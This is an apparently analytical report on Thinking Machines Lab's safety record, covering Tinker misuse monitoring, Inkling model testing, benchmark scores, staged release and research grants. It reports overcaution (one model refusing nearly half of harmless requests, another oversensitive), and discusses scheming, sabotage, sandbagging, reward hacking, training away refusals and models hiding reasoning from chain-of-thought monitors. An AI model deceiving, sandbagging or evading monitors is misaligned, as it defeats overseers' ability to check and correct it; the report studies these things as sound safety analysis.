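Customers' training examples pass through the company's machines, as does everything their models write there. The service terms allow the company to review this material, automatically or by hand, but don't require it to. The company may still do so routinely. Promising to monitor customers could make it liable for anything it missed, so its lawyers would probably insist on this wording either way.

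According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Privacy Notice* (2026), the company also collects IP addresses, approximate locations and activity logs. It may use personal information to prevent misuse and may pass it to government authorities. Neither document explains what the company checks, so it might run every dataset through a filter or only investigate complaints.

The company's privacy promises make monitoring harder. It keeps customers' content only as long as needed to provide the service and comply with the law, so it may have deleted the early evidence by the time a pattern of misuse becomes clear. It also promises not to use that content to improve its own technology. Read literally, this would prevent it from training a misuse detector on the harmful datasets it finds.

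Thinking Machines also cannot rely on job size to detect misuse. Askin and colleagues spoiled a model with a dataset so small that one pass over it would cost about 90 cents on Qwen3-8B, assuming 500 tokens per example. Reading the training data would catch an obvious case like this, but not bad behaviour passed on through harmless-looking text. Testing the finished model on a standard set of harmful requests would be more reliable.

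The company may suspend a customer immediately for breaking the acceptable use policy or creating a security risk, and it may end the agreement at any time for any reason. Customers who leave on good terms have 30 days to export their data and weights, but the company doesn't have to give that time to customers it removes for breaking the rules.

All of this depends on the trained model staying on Tinker. Customers can download any checkpoint (a saved version of their trained weights) at any time. Most of the base models are public, so a customer can combine a checkpoint with its base model and run the result privately. The company's rules still formally apply, but it can no longer see what the model is doing or get the file back.

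There are good reasons to allow downloads. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that organisations can run open-weight models on infrastructure they control, which gives them more choice over hosting and costs. Thinking Machines Lab also retires old models, and when it withdrew 19 on 12 June 2026, including all the Llama models, customers who had trained adapters for them could keep using those adapters only elsewhere.

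Still, the terms let the company decide whether to permit downloads, and for which models. It could test a trained model before allowing its download, or make new customers wait, but it hasn't announced either measure.

### The enforcement record

As of late November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab does not appear to have published how many Tinker accounts it has suspended or why, and no incident of misuse on the service seems to have become public. The company's review of Tinker's first year, *One Year of Tinker* (2026), has a section on privacy and security but none on misuse.

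The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that the service is safe. Misuse may be rare, or the company may deal with it quietly. It may also happen after users download their models. Someone who found a harmful model online probably couldn't tell that it was trained on Tinker.

The lack of figures is harder to excuse. Publishing the number of suspended accounts would reveal nothing about any customer's data, and the terms allow the company to share aggregated usage statistics, so confidentiality doesn't explain the omission. Publishing figures would also take little work. For example, a report of 40 suspensions, with a sentence on each type of misuse, would show that the company was checking for misuse.

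Outside researchers can't easily test whether Tinker catches misuse, because they would have to submit harmful training jobs and see what happened. The terms prohibit harmful use, attempts to get around the company's restrictions, and benchmarking of the service, with no exception for safety testing, so researchers would need the company's permission first.

### How the research helps sell the service

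Tinker offers only LoRA, so potential customers need to know whether LoRA is good enough. John Schulman and colleagues answered that question in their post.

Thinking Machines Lab now promotes Tinker by telling customers on the product page that its research shows LoRA matching full fine-tuning "with the right setup", but the page doesn't mention that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets. The documentation makes a narrower claim, limited to many important uses, especially RL.

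The free recipes in the Tinker Cookbook also bring in business because they run on Tinker, which users pay for. So does Inkling, which Willison describes as a base model for fine-tuning on Tinker. The company acknowledges that Inkling is not the strongest model available. In its anniversary review, the company presents its research and recipes as part of what makes the service useful.

None of this makes the research less reliable. Thinking Machines also published results that were bad for sales, such as LoRA's shortfall in the company's own distillation experiments. Publishing them is evidence of honest research, though not of concern about misuse.

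### Whether a hosted service is safer than a download

The better argument for Tinker as a safety measure is that any fine-tuning it draws away from private machines happens where someone could notice a problem. Anyone who wants to train harmful behaviour into Qwen can download it, rent GPUs and do the work unobserved. On Tinker, the same person has to give their training data and a payment method to a company that can cut off their access.

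But Tinker also brings in people who could not have done the work alone, since its main attraction is that customers don't need to understand the infrastructure. One customer quoted on the product page says that experiments that used to take weeks can now give results within a day. Someone with bad intentions gets the same help. Nobody has measured how many potential misusers are held back by a lack of technical skill, so it isn't clear which effect is larger. The advantage of hosting also depends on the company using what it can see.

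The company has the most control over models whose weights it hasn't released. Inkling 2 Small was at first available only through Tinker, so a suspended customer lost access to the model and could not use an adapter for it anywhere else. The original Inkling's weights were public from the day it came out, so a customer suspended for misusing it can download a copy and keep using the model.

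## What was tested and disclosed when the Inkling models were released

Thinking Machines Lab released four Inkling models between July and November 2026. They were the first test of its pledge to prevent misuse of its released models, because the system for live collaboration between people and AI that it had shown in May was only a preview.

The two July models take text, images and audio as input and produce text. Inkling-Small performs about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of its size, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). Both are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them.

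| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Announced | When anyone could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 15 July | The same day |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 15 July, as a preview | 30 July |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 5 November | Planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 20 November | The same day |

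Inkling-Small's weights came two weeks after Inkling's because the company had not finished testing it, as Axios reported at the time.

### The tests on the July models

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes Thinking Machines Lab's own tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small, tests by four outside organisations, and tests of altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests. The lab published it just after releasing Inkling-Small, about two weeks after it had permanently released Inkling's weights.

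The company's own tests had three tracks:

- **Dangerous specialist abilities.** These tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). They measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings.
- **General misuse.** The company made direct requests for harmful content and also tested how the models behaved when they could use software tools.
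- **Text, images and sound.** The company paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in all three formats.

The pairs matter because a model can look safe by refusing anything that resembles a dangerous request. Testing different formats is also important, since a model that refuses a typed question may still answer it when it appears in a photograph or a recording.

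The outside testers each took a different area and had access to Inkling before its release.

| Tester | Type of organisation | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Data and evaluation company | General misuse, judged against Thinking Machines Lab's model spec |
| Handshake AI | Supplier of training data from human experts | Vulnerable users: suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, child safety |
| FAR.AI | Non-profit safety research group | Drawing out dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities |
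| Apollo Research | Evaluator that specialises in deceptive AI behaviour | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model notices that it is under test |

Apollo's work is probably the best evidence of the company's commitment to safety. Few customers choose a model for fine-tuning by its tendency to scheme, and the founding pledge on misuse doesn't cover a model's own behaviour, so a company that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at the first three testers.

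In its summary of the results, the company reports that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open models or, "where relevant", did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The first finding is about what the model can do, and the second is about how readily it does it when asked. The summary is harder to judge because readers can't tell which finding applies to which area.

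Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) briefly covers loss of control, the risk that a system acts against its operators. The company tested Inkling for strategic deception, sabotage and the ability to carry out long tasks, and found it materially below the best public models. This suggests Inkling could do less damage than those models, but it does not show whether Inkling ever tries to deceive anyone.

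The company also looked for problems in everyday use, such as flattery, manipulation, emotional dependence and agreement with a user's delusions. Outside testers held long conversations with the model because a single answer rarely reveals these problems. The company acknowledges one remaining weakness, which is that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. It advises businesses to add a filter such as Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta. The filter helps businesses that run customer chatbots, but people who download the weights to get harmful answers won't install it.

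### What the published scores measure

Three of the 24 rows of test results in the Inkling card are about safety. All three measure how the model responds to requests it should refuse, or to harmless requests that resemble them.

FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, has 500 prompts that experts wrote to get help with weapons, terrorism and serious crime, often by disguising the purpose. A grader checks each answer against yes-or-no questions specific to that prompt. Each prompt also has a benign counterpart. A higher score means less harmful help on the adversarial prompts and fewer unnecessary refusals on the benign ones, so a model that refused everything would get 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

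StrongREJECT is a list of about 300 plainly forbidden requests. Its grader gives little weight to an answer that technically complies but is too vague or wrong to be useful, because earlier tests had counted such answers as successful attacks. In the company's tables, a higher score again means a safer result.

The table combines results from the Inkling card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

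| Model | Developer | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines Lab | Open | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | Open | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
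| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Closed | 91.3% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

The two FORTRESS scores are the closest the company has published to a measure of its first pledge, which was to prevent misuse while maximizing users' freedom. Inkling does fairly well on both. Claude Fable 5 gave much less harmful help than Inkling but refused nearly half of the harmless requests. Reducing harmful help doesn't require refusing that many, since Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 13 points higher than Inkling on the adversarial prompts and less than 2 points lower on the benign ones. GPT 5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both.

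StrongREJECT barely distinguishes these models. Every model in the two cards scored between 97.4% and 99.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Inkling exactly, though it scored 42 points lower on FORTRESS.

The company describes its internal results as "in line with other open-weight models". This description is not very informative, at least on FORTRESS, where the open models in the two cards score from 32.0% to 86.3%. Inkling-Small scored lower than four of the six other open models in its own card, and the company still released it. That was defensible if the score was acceptable regardless of how other models did, but the company has not published a minimum acceptable score.

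### Testing the models without their refusals

Someone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, even if it scores high on refusal tests, so the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its CBRN and cyber tests on them.

Thinking Machines Lab tested cooperative versions of the models because a model that refuses to answer scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge whether or not it has the knowledge. The lab reported that these versions gave no new help with CBRN or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open models.

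This is the right test for an open release, and the company was right to run it before publishing the weights. But calling the study a test of worst-case capabilities goes too far, because the altered versions, as described, learned only to comply. OpenAI, whose framework for testing fine-tuning risks the company credits, went further with its own open-weight models in 2025. It trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before measuring them. A determined attacker could also add skills to Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab designed to be a good base for doing so.

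### Whether one more open model adds risk

The company released both models because it judged that they were "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This judgment concerns marginal risk, the danger one more release adds, rather than the total danger from all open models.

The argument is good for Inkling, because the company's own results show that stronger open models already existed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of using a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack would probably do better with GLM, which anyone could already download. Withholding Inkling would have protected almost nobody, and it would have deprived users of what Willison called a viable new American contender among open models, competitive with those from China.

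Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling could make existing harms easier to cause because of the range of inputs it accepts, or because it is easy to customize or access. Audio is the least clear case, because fewer open models could already do what Inkling does with sound. In the Inkling-Small card, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 is the only open model from another developer with any audio scores, and both Inklings beat it on all three tests. Inkling only writes text, so it can't imitate anyone's voice, which limits the danger.

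The argument gets weaker if every developer relies on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers treat any increase in danger below 5% as immaterial. If 20 releases in a row are each 4% more dangerous than the best open model before them, every developer can truthfully report no material added risk, but the last model is about 2.2 times as dangerous as the model the first release was compared with (1.04²⁰ ≈ 2.19).

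A stricter rule, under which no release may exceed the current best open model at all, would stop this drift, but it would still let the least careful developer set the standard. If two companies each have a model that could help an amateur attack a hospital's network, neither can justify releasing it by pointing to existing models until a third company releases a similar model without testing it. Because nobody can recall released weights, the level used for comparison can only rise.

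An absolute limit avoids both problems. A company could name an ability, such as reliably finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software, and commit to keeping any model with that ability closed whatever its competitors had done. Companies that kept to the limit would lose out, and the dangerous model would be available anyway, so a small company has a fair reason to object. The limit would matter most for the first developer to reach that ability, who couldn't justify a release by pointing to an existing model.

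The company partly accepts this. It calls a finding that a model doesn't extend the frontier "important but not sufficient", and expects to change its approach as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not named a capability that would make it keep a model closed.

### How staged release is supposed to work

Staged release is the company's plan for models to which the marginal-risk argument no longer applies. Access widens in steps, and the provider gathers evidence at each one:

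1. A small, vetted group can send prompts to the model. Defenders can use this time to find and patch weaknesses, as Anthropic's selected partners did with Claude Mythos Preview.
2. The public gets access through a monitored service, so that the provider can see what kinds of misuse people attempt while it can still block them.
3. Customers can fine-tune the model on the provider's machines. Defenders can build specialised tools this way. The winners of a hacking-defence contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
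4. Anyone can download the weights.

The company also wants to let vetted safety researchers study a model's internals before the public can. It points out that researchers needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusals are.

The company acknowledges a tension in the plan. Society prepares for a capable model by working with it, but wider access also lets in more people who might misuse it. Moving slowly has a drawback too, because defences that people build around one model may be out of date by the time the next arrives. The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, and it stresses that the steps don't lead automatically to open weights.

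Judging by its own description of the release process, the company skipped the early stages for Inkling. Outside testers had access first, but the public got the hosted model and the weights on the same day. The company can defend this with the marginal-risk argument, since the early stages are meant to prepare people for abilities they haven't faced before.

Staging also suits the company's business, because a new model is available only on Tinker for a while, and customers have to pay to use it there.

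### Inkling 2 Small, with weights held back for safety testing

The company first applied the plan explicitly to Inkling 2 Small. When it launched the model on 5 November, Thinking Machines Lab kept the weights closed, citing the staged-release post. It intended to publish them the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. In the meantime, customers could not download the versions they had fine-tuned on Tinker. It is unclear whether the weights came out on schedule.

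This improved on the July launch in one way: if the testers had found something serious, the company could still have kept the weights private, restricted the hosted model or shut it down. But a delay is only valuable if the company is willing to use those options, and it announced the licence and the expected week of release before the testing was complete. It wrote of publishing after the tests but didn't say what result would stop it.

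The order of events was also less cautious for Inkling 2 Small. Outside testers examined the first Inkling before customers could use it, but paying customers could fine-tune Inkling 2 Small while outside testing was still going on. The company had even tried early versions on real programming work through OpenCode, an open-source coding program, under the name Fledge-Alpha. This was probably harmless for a model of this strength, but testing would have to finish before any public access to a model that could do serious damage even through a monitored service.

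The one-week delay before downloads also cost the company little, since it earns its money from hosting. The delay is therefore weak evidence of a commitment to safety, though a company with no interest in safety might not have delayed at all.

According to The Tribune, the company disclosed that the new model is overly sensitive to requests about mental health and user safety, which probably means it declines some ordinary questions or treats them as emergencies. The company listed this as a fault, along with poor formatting. Counting oversensitivity as a fault fits its general preference for users' freedom.

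### Inkling 2 Mini and the monitoring of hidden reasoning

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights on 20 November. It needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, while Inkling needs at least 600 even when compressed. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes the company's researchers running it offline on a laptop during a flight.

The marginal-risk argument is harder to apply to Inkling 2 Mini, because the answer depends on which models it is compared with. It is far weaker than the best open models, scoring 48.2% on the programming test DeepSWE against 72.1% for Inkling 2 Small. But the company advertises it as the best on that test among open models with fewer than 100 billion weights, the size people can run on ordinary hardware. The release therefore did offer something new to people who want to use a laptop rather than rent chips from a company that keeps records. Coding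 skill at this level is mostly useful for harmless things, so the release was probably reasonable, but the company's own criteria include accessibility, which matters more here than raw ability.

The release also includes the company's most direct safety research on its own models. Reasoning models usually write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read this text for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive, but only if the text contains the reasoning.

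Inkling 2 Mini has a design that might weaken this check. It runs its middle layers three times for every token, so it can do more thinking per word and write less of it down. To measure the effect, the company trained a research version in which the number of passes can vary. It then tested how long a task the model could complete without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person:

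- With one pass, the model managed tasks of about 16 seconds.
- With three passes, it managed tasks of about 37 seconds.
- On a test of reasoning in many dependent steps, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had in training.

The design does hide some of the model's reasoning. With more passes, the written chain of thought got shorter but stayed readable, and the model showed no upward trend on sabotage tests. The hidden reasoning was equivalent to 37 seconds of human effort, which leaves little room for an elaborate plan. The trend is more worrying than the current amount, because a larger model with more passes could hide more.

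The company tested whether a feature it was advertising reduced safety, reported that it did, and released the variable version so that other researchers can repeat the measurements. A company indifferent to safety would have had less reason to do this. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* notes that the model's card also reports internal safety tests.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

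If refusals don't last in an open model, a developer could instead try to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. Thinking Machines Lab presents this as a research hypothesis. The company suspects that, contrary to a common assumption in the field, some dangerous abilities don't appear on their own as a model gets more intelligent. Its main example is biology. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon consists of specific findings, such as protocols, conditions, reagents and results. A model learns these from particular documents and couldn't easily work them out.

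The company cites two studies from 2025 in which researchers removed documents about CBRN subjects before training. The resulting models did worse on tests of harmful ability and about as well on everything else. In one study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected after training. An attacker can undo a model's refusals with a small amount of training, but has to find and supply any knowledge the model never learned.

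The company gives two reasons to doubt the filter. A capable model might work out what was removed, and the boundary between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may be too blurred for a filter to separate them. The second problem looks worse for cyberattacks than for biology, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. The company trained Inkling 2 Small heavily on coding, and no filter could remove the offensive skills it learned.

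A third problem with filtering is that a model can look things up. O'Brien's team found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini, which can store fewer facts than a large model, makes up for this by using search and tools well. Filtering therefore protects best against someone working offline with a model that has no search tool, but anyone running an open model can add one.

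It isn't clear whether the company filtered Inkling's training data in this way. Thinking Machines says only that its processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives".

### What the company has not published

The claims about dangerous abilities matter most for an open release, but they have the least published support. Neither the July model cards nor the staged-release post gives a score for any CBRN, cyber, deception or sabotage test, or names the tests or the open models used for comparison. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the prompts could guide attackers. But a table of scores for Inkling and the comparison models would let readers check the central claim without helping attackers. As an invented example, it might show that Inkling scored 40% on a weapons-knowledge test and two older open models scored 42% and 45%.

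The company summarised the outside testers' conclusions in its own words and did not publish their reports with the models. It also did not say how much time and access the testers had, or whether they may publish their findings. Open weights partly make up for these omissions because any group with enough hardware can run its own tests on Inkling, but only after the company has made the release decision that the group would want to check.

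The Inkling card also describes the training data only briefly, as public, purchased and synthetic. Axios reported that some of the final-phase training data came from other open models, including Kimi K2.5. Traits can pass between models this way, so safety researchers would want to know which models were used and how much of the data came from them. There is no sign that Inkling simply inherited Kimi's weaknesses, since it scored 24 points higher than Kimi on the adversarial FORTRESS prompts.

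In the staged-release post, the company promised a fuller framework covering evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions (the results that would make it halt a release). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the framework, although it has released two more models since.

The law probably doesn't require Thinking Machines to publish a safety framework. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires one only from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. For Inkling that is 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, roughly a tenth of the threshold. The company's revenue is also well below $500 million.

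The lack of a published model spec is harder to explain. In its third founding pledge, the company promised to share model specs with outside researchers. It evidently has one, because Scale AI tested Inkling against it, but it does not appear to have published it. Without the spec, outside researchers can't tell what Scale AI counted as a violation or compare how Inkling behaves with how the company wants it to behave. Because the spec already exists and would contain no dangerous information, the company could keep this part of its promise with almost no effort or risk.

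## What the lab has shared with outside safety researchers

Thinking Machines Lab promised in its second founding pledge to share recipes for building safe AI systems with the industry, and in its third to share code, datasets and model specs with outside alignment researchers. Both pledges can be checked largely by counting what the lab has shared.

### The blog posts by subject

The lab's blog, Connectionism, has published at least seven posts since it opened in September 2025. browse.sh's *Explore the Thinking Machines Lab Blog (Connectionism)*, a guide for programs that read the site, lists the first five and notes that company announcements go in a separate news section.

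| Date | Post | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | Why the same prompt gets different answers | Infrastructure research |
| 26 September 2025 | *Modular Manifolds* | Controlling the size of weights in training | Infrastructure research |
| 29 September 2025 | *LoRA Without Regret* | Cheaper fine-tuning | Infrastructure research |
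| 27 October 2025 | *On-Policy Distillation* | Training a small model with a larger one as grader | Infrastructure research |
| 11 May 2026 | *Interaction Models* | Live collaboration between people and AI | Neither |
| 10 July 2026 | *The Future Worth Building Is Human* | The company's mission | Neither |
| Around the start of August 2026 | *A Safe Path to Open Weights* | Releasing weights safely | Safety |

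Thinking Machines Lab might object to the two "neither" entries, since its mission essay argues that an AI system should know when to invite oversight and that people work best with a machine they can interrupt and correct. Someone who can interrupt a model may well catch a mistake sooner. But the essay reports no experiments, and the May post is mainly about collaboration, not preventing harm. Counting the essay as safety would raise the total to only two of seven posts.

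The company published its first safety post about seventeen and a half months after it launched. For most of that time it had no model of its own to release, which excuses some of the delay. But it had been running Tinker for ten months when the post came out, and could have written about how to fine-tune a model without weakening its refusals, or how to screen customers' training jobs.

The blog has also been less regular than the company's 2025 plan to publish "frequently" suggested. The company published four posts in seven weeks, then none for more than six months.

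Counting posts is a crude measure because it gives a short essay the same weight as months of experiments. It also leaves out safety work published elsewhere, such as the measurements of hidden reasoning in Inkling 2 Mini, which the company released on 20 November 2026 and which is small enough to run on a laptop.

### How much of the safety work others could copy

For the second pledge, the amount of usable detail matters more than the number of posts. *LoRA Without Regret* gives ranks, batch sizes and learning rates, so an engineer at a competing company could start using it the same day. Other people reproduced its main results on different models.

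*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is much harder to use. A competitor could copy its outline of testing and staged release, but Thinking Machines Lab doesn't say how many examples it used to remove the models' refusals for its own tests, how long it trained, which tests it ran afterwards or what score would have worried it, so two companies could follow the post and run very different tests.

The company has a reason to withhold some of this, since instructions for removing refusals could help attackers. That reason is weaker for the training settings, because other researchers have already published ways to corrupt a model with a few thousand examples, and it doesn't apply to the scores that would stop a release.

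The hidden-reasoning work on Inkling 2 Mini is closer to a method others can try on their own designs, because the company released the research model as well as the results.

### Code, datasets and model specs

The company has shared code. Its batch-invariant kernels, which make a model's answers reproducible, are public, and the developers of two major server programs have built the idea into their software. The Tinker Cookbook is a free library of training programs. Both are general tools that alignment researchers can also use. Karvonen and Reuter used results from the company's post on the kernels in their work on checking AI providers, and Redwood Research was one of Tinker's first users.

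A researcher can run the kernels on any suitable GPU without dealing with the company, but the Cookbook's programs run on the company's Tinker service, which charges by the token.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes its own test of paired harmful and harmless prompts in 17 languages, but it doesn't offer the test to others. The test would be an obvious dataset to share because outside researchers could use it to check whether a model that refuses a request in English will answer it in another language.

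Keeping a test private helps prevent developers from training on its prompts, which would make the scores much less informative. The company could publish half of the pairs, giving everyone else a useful test in many languages, and keep the rest private. A model that did much better on the public half would probably have trained on it.

Outsiders know little about the data used to train Inkling. Willison wrote that the model's separate document on that data had "almost nothing of interest in it".

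The company does not appear to have published its model spec.

### What the safety grants are for

Thinking Machines Lab's most direct offer to outside safety researchers is its Safety Research Grants programme, whose terms are dated 24 August 2026. Each grant provides up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. The company lists seven directions it finds promising and invites proposals on other subjects.

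A full grant would pay for more than 4,000 fine-tuning passes on Inkling over the dataset that Askin and colleagues used to spoil a model, at about $11.50 per pass.

Three of the directions are about making models safer to release. One is whether fine-tuning can help defenders more than attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can fix 30 of 100 software flaws and exploit 20, and that after training on defensive skills it fixes 55 and exploits 25. The larger defensive gain would be misleading if an attacker could get the model to exploit 45 with a day of extra training, because the model would have had the offensive skill all along and the defensive training would only have hidden it. The company warns about this and about sandbagging, where a model does badly only while someone is measuring it.

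Another direction is finding dangerous documents in training data, which is difficult because they are rare. If 10,000 out of a billion documents are dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will remove about 10 million harmless documents along with 9,900 dangerous ones. The company wants filters that avoid this and still work when someone paraphrases or disguises the text. It also notes that good labels require scarce experts, who can't be paid with Tinker credits.

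The company also asks for safeguards that survive later training, both by attackers and by ordinary users who might weaken them by accident. It accepts that this may not be possible and says negative results would help too.

The next two directions concern unwanted behaviour that models learn in training. The first is whether harmless-looking fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour generally, as deliberately harmful training did in experiments by Askin and colleagues. The company also asks whether a model could learn planning, tool use and specialist knowledge separately, then combine them into dangerous behaviour it had never been shown. If so, checking customers' datasets one at a time wouldn't catch the problem, because each would look fine. The second direction is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task. The company is particularly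 interested in models that learn to fool the systems monitoring their written reasoning, and in whether that behaviour carries over to new tasks.

The last two directions are about measurement. The company wants estimates of how much a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data and computing, and of how much harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do. It also asks whether small training runs can predict the results of large ones. A developer needs this evidence to decide when to stop a release.

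These are good questions, and the answers to some could hurt the company's business. If ordinary fine-tuning sometimes makes a model dangerous by accident, Tinker's customers may already be making dangerous models. A proof that no safeguard survives retraining would strengthen the case against open weights. A company that only wanted publicity could have picked more comfortable topics. But nearly all of the questions involve fine-tuning, so the research would also show other people what Tinker can do.

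### Who decides what researchers can publish

Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the company chooses participants at its sole discretion, though the grant announcement also refers applicants to separate selection criteria. Proposals are not confidential and may become public.

Government employees can't apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution. This excludes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, one of the groups the company credits for the research on filtering training data that it hopes to build on. The rule is probably a legal precaution against giving things of value to officials.

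Participants keep ownership of their work, and the company encourages them to publish it under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. The terms require participants to pursue the research diligently, but not to submit progress reports or a final paper.

Under the terms, a participant must send the company a copy of anything that uses its materials or refers to it, and wait for written approval before publishing. A paper about fine-tuning Inkling on Tinker could hardly avoid mentioning the company, so in practice the rule covers nearly all the research the grants would pay for. The terms don't set a deadline for the company's answer or limit its reasons for refusing.

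A group might find that a cheap training run removes Inkling's safeguards and gives the model an ability the company said it lacked. This finding would be important to the public and embarrassing for the company, which could block publication by not replying. The company may never do this, and doing so would damage its reputation if people found out. But a funder that wants independent results can easily avoid the problem. For example, it can ask for 30 days to check a paper for security risks and confidential information, after which the researchers are free to publish.

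The terms also give the company a permanent licence to use participants' work for any legal purpose, including training its models. This adds little for published work, because the open licence already allows most uses. It matters more for unpublished work, since the company could refuse to let a paper be published and still use its contents.

Researchers also need approval to acknowledge the grant, and they must use wording that the company provides or consents to. Many journals require authors to disclose who funded them, so a researcher could be unable to meet both the journal's and the funder's requirements.

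Tinker's ordinary service terms also still apply to participants, with no exception for safety testing. The grant announcement invites research on adversarial fine-tuning, which means training a model to drop its safeguards. An approved proposal presumably counts as permission, but that isn't written in the terms.

Universities may be able to negotiate, because a separate agreement between a participant's organisation and the company overrides the standard terms wherever the two conflict. A researcher applying alone has less bargaining power and takes on more risk, because participants must cover the company's legal costs if someone sues over their work, while the company caps its liability to them at $100.

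Researchers who can fund their own work avoid the grant's conditions. Inkling's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can study them and publish the results without asking permission. Small experiments on Tinker cost a few dollars, and the approval rule for grants doesn't apply to ordinary customers. A group that expects to find something unwelcome might be better off without the grant.

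### Cash for interactivity, credits for safety

A few months earlier, the company started a similar programme for research on interactivity, the subject of its May blog post. Thinking Machines' *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) offers each participant $100,000 in cash.

| | Interactivity grants | Safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 1 June 2026 | 24 August 2026 |
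| Amount | $100,000 | Up to $50,000 |
| Form | Cash | Tinker credits, which expire after 12 months |
| University overhead | Up to 10% of the grant | None |
| Approval needed before publishing | Yes | Yes |

The grants differ by more than their dollar amounts. A researcher can spend cash on salaries, equipment or another company's computers, but can spend credits only on Tinker. The credits also cost the company less than their face value, because it only has to supply the computing. If each dollar of credit cost it a hypothetical 60 cents, a full safety grant would cost $30,000, less than a third of an interactivity grant. Some recipients might also become paying customers later.

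The company offered cash for research on a feature it was developing, and its own service for research on safety. This is some evidence of its priorities, but there are other explanations. Studies of how people work with AI often need paid participants and custom equipment, while the safety questions mostly need the kind of training that Tinker provides. The company may also have agreed separately to give some safety researchers cash.

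Thinking Machines used the same wording for its approval rule in June, for research on interactivity, where it had little reason to fear unfavorable findings. The company therefore probably reused a standard document rather than writing the rule to suppress safety findings. The rule has the same effect either way, and the company had nearly three months to notice that it suits safety research badly.

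Neither set of terms gives the number of grants or a total budget, so it's unclear which subject gets more support overall. For example, ten interactivity grants would cost $1 million, while forty full safety grants would have a face value of $2 million. Results will take longer to judge, because a participant who received credits in October 2026 has until October 2027 to use them.

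## The departures of cofounders and who controls the company

Four of Thinking Machines Lab's six cofounders left between October 2025 and July 2026. Mira Murati, the chief executive, and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remain. The founding pledges have no dates, thresholds or outside enforcement, so whether the company keeps them depends largely on who works there and who has the final say.

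### Who left and who arrived

| Date | Person | Role at the company | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Cofounder | Meta |
| 14 January 2026 | Barret Zoph | Cofounder and chief technology officer | OpenAI, then Google |
| 14 January 2026 | Luke Metz | Cofounder | OpenAI |
| 14 January 2026 | Sam Schoenholz | Member of the founding team | OpenAI |
| By June 2026 | Joshua Gross | Member of the founding team | Meta |
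| 28 July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Cofounder | OpenAI |

Meta started recruiting the company's staff in the summer of 2025. According to Observer, it recruited aggressively after Murati rejected its $1 billion offer for the whole company, a surprisingly low figure given that investors valued it at $12 billion that July. Tulloch turned Meta down at first but accepted in October. By June 2026 Meta had hired five members of the founding team, most recently Gross, who now leads engineering teams there.

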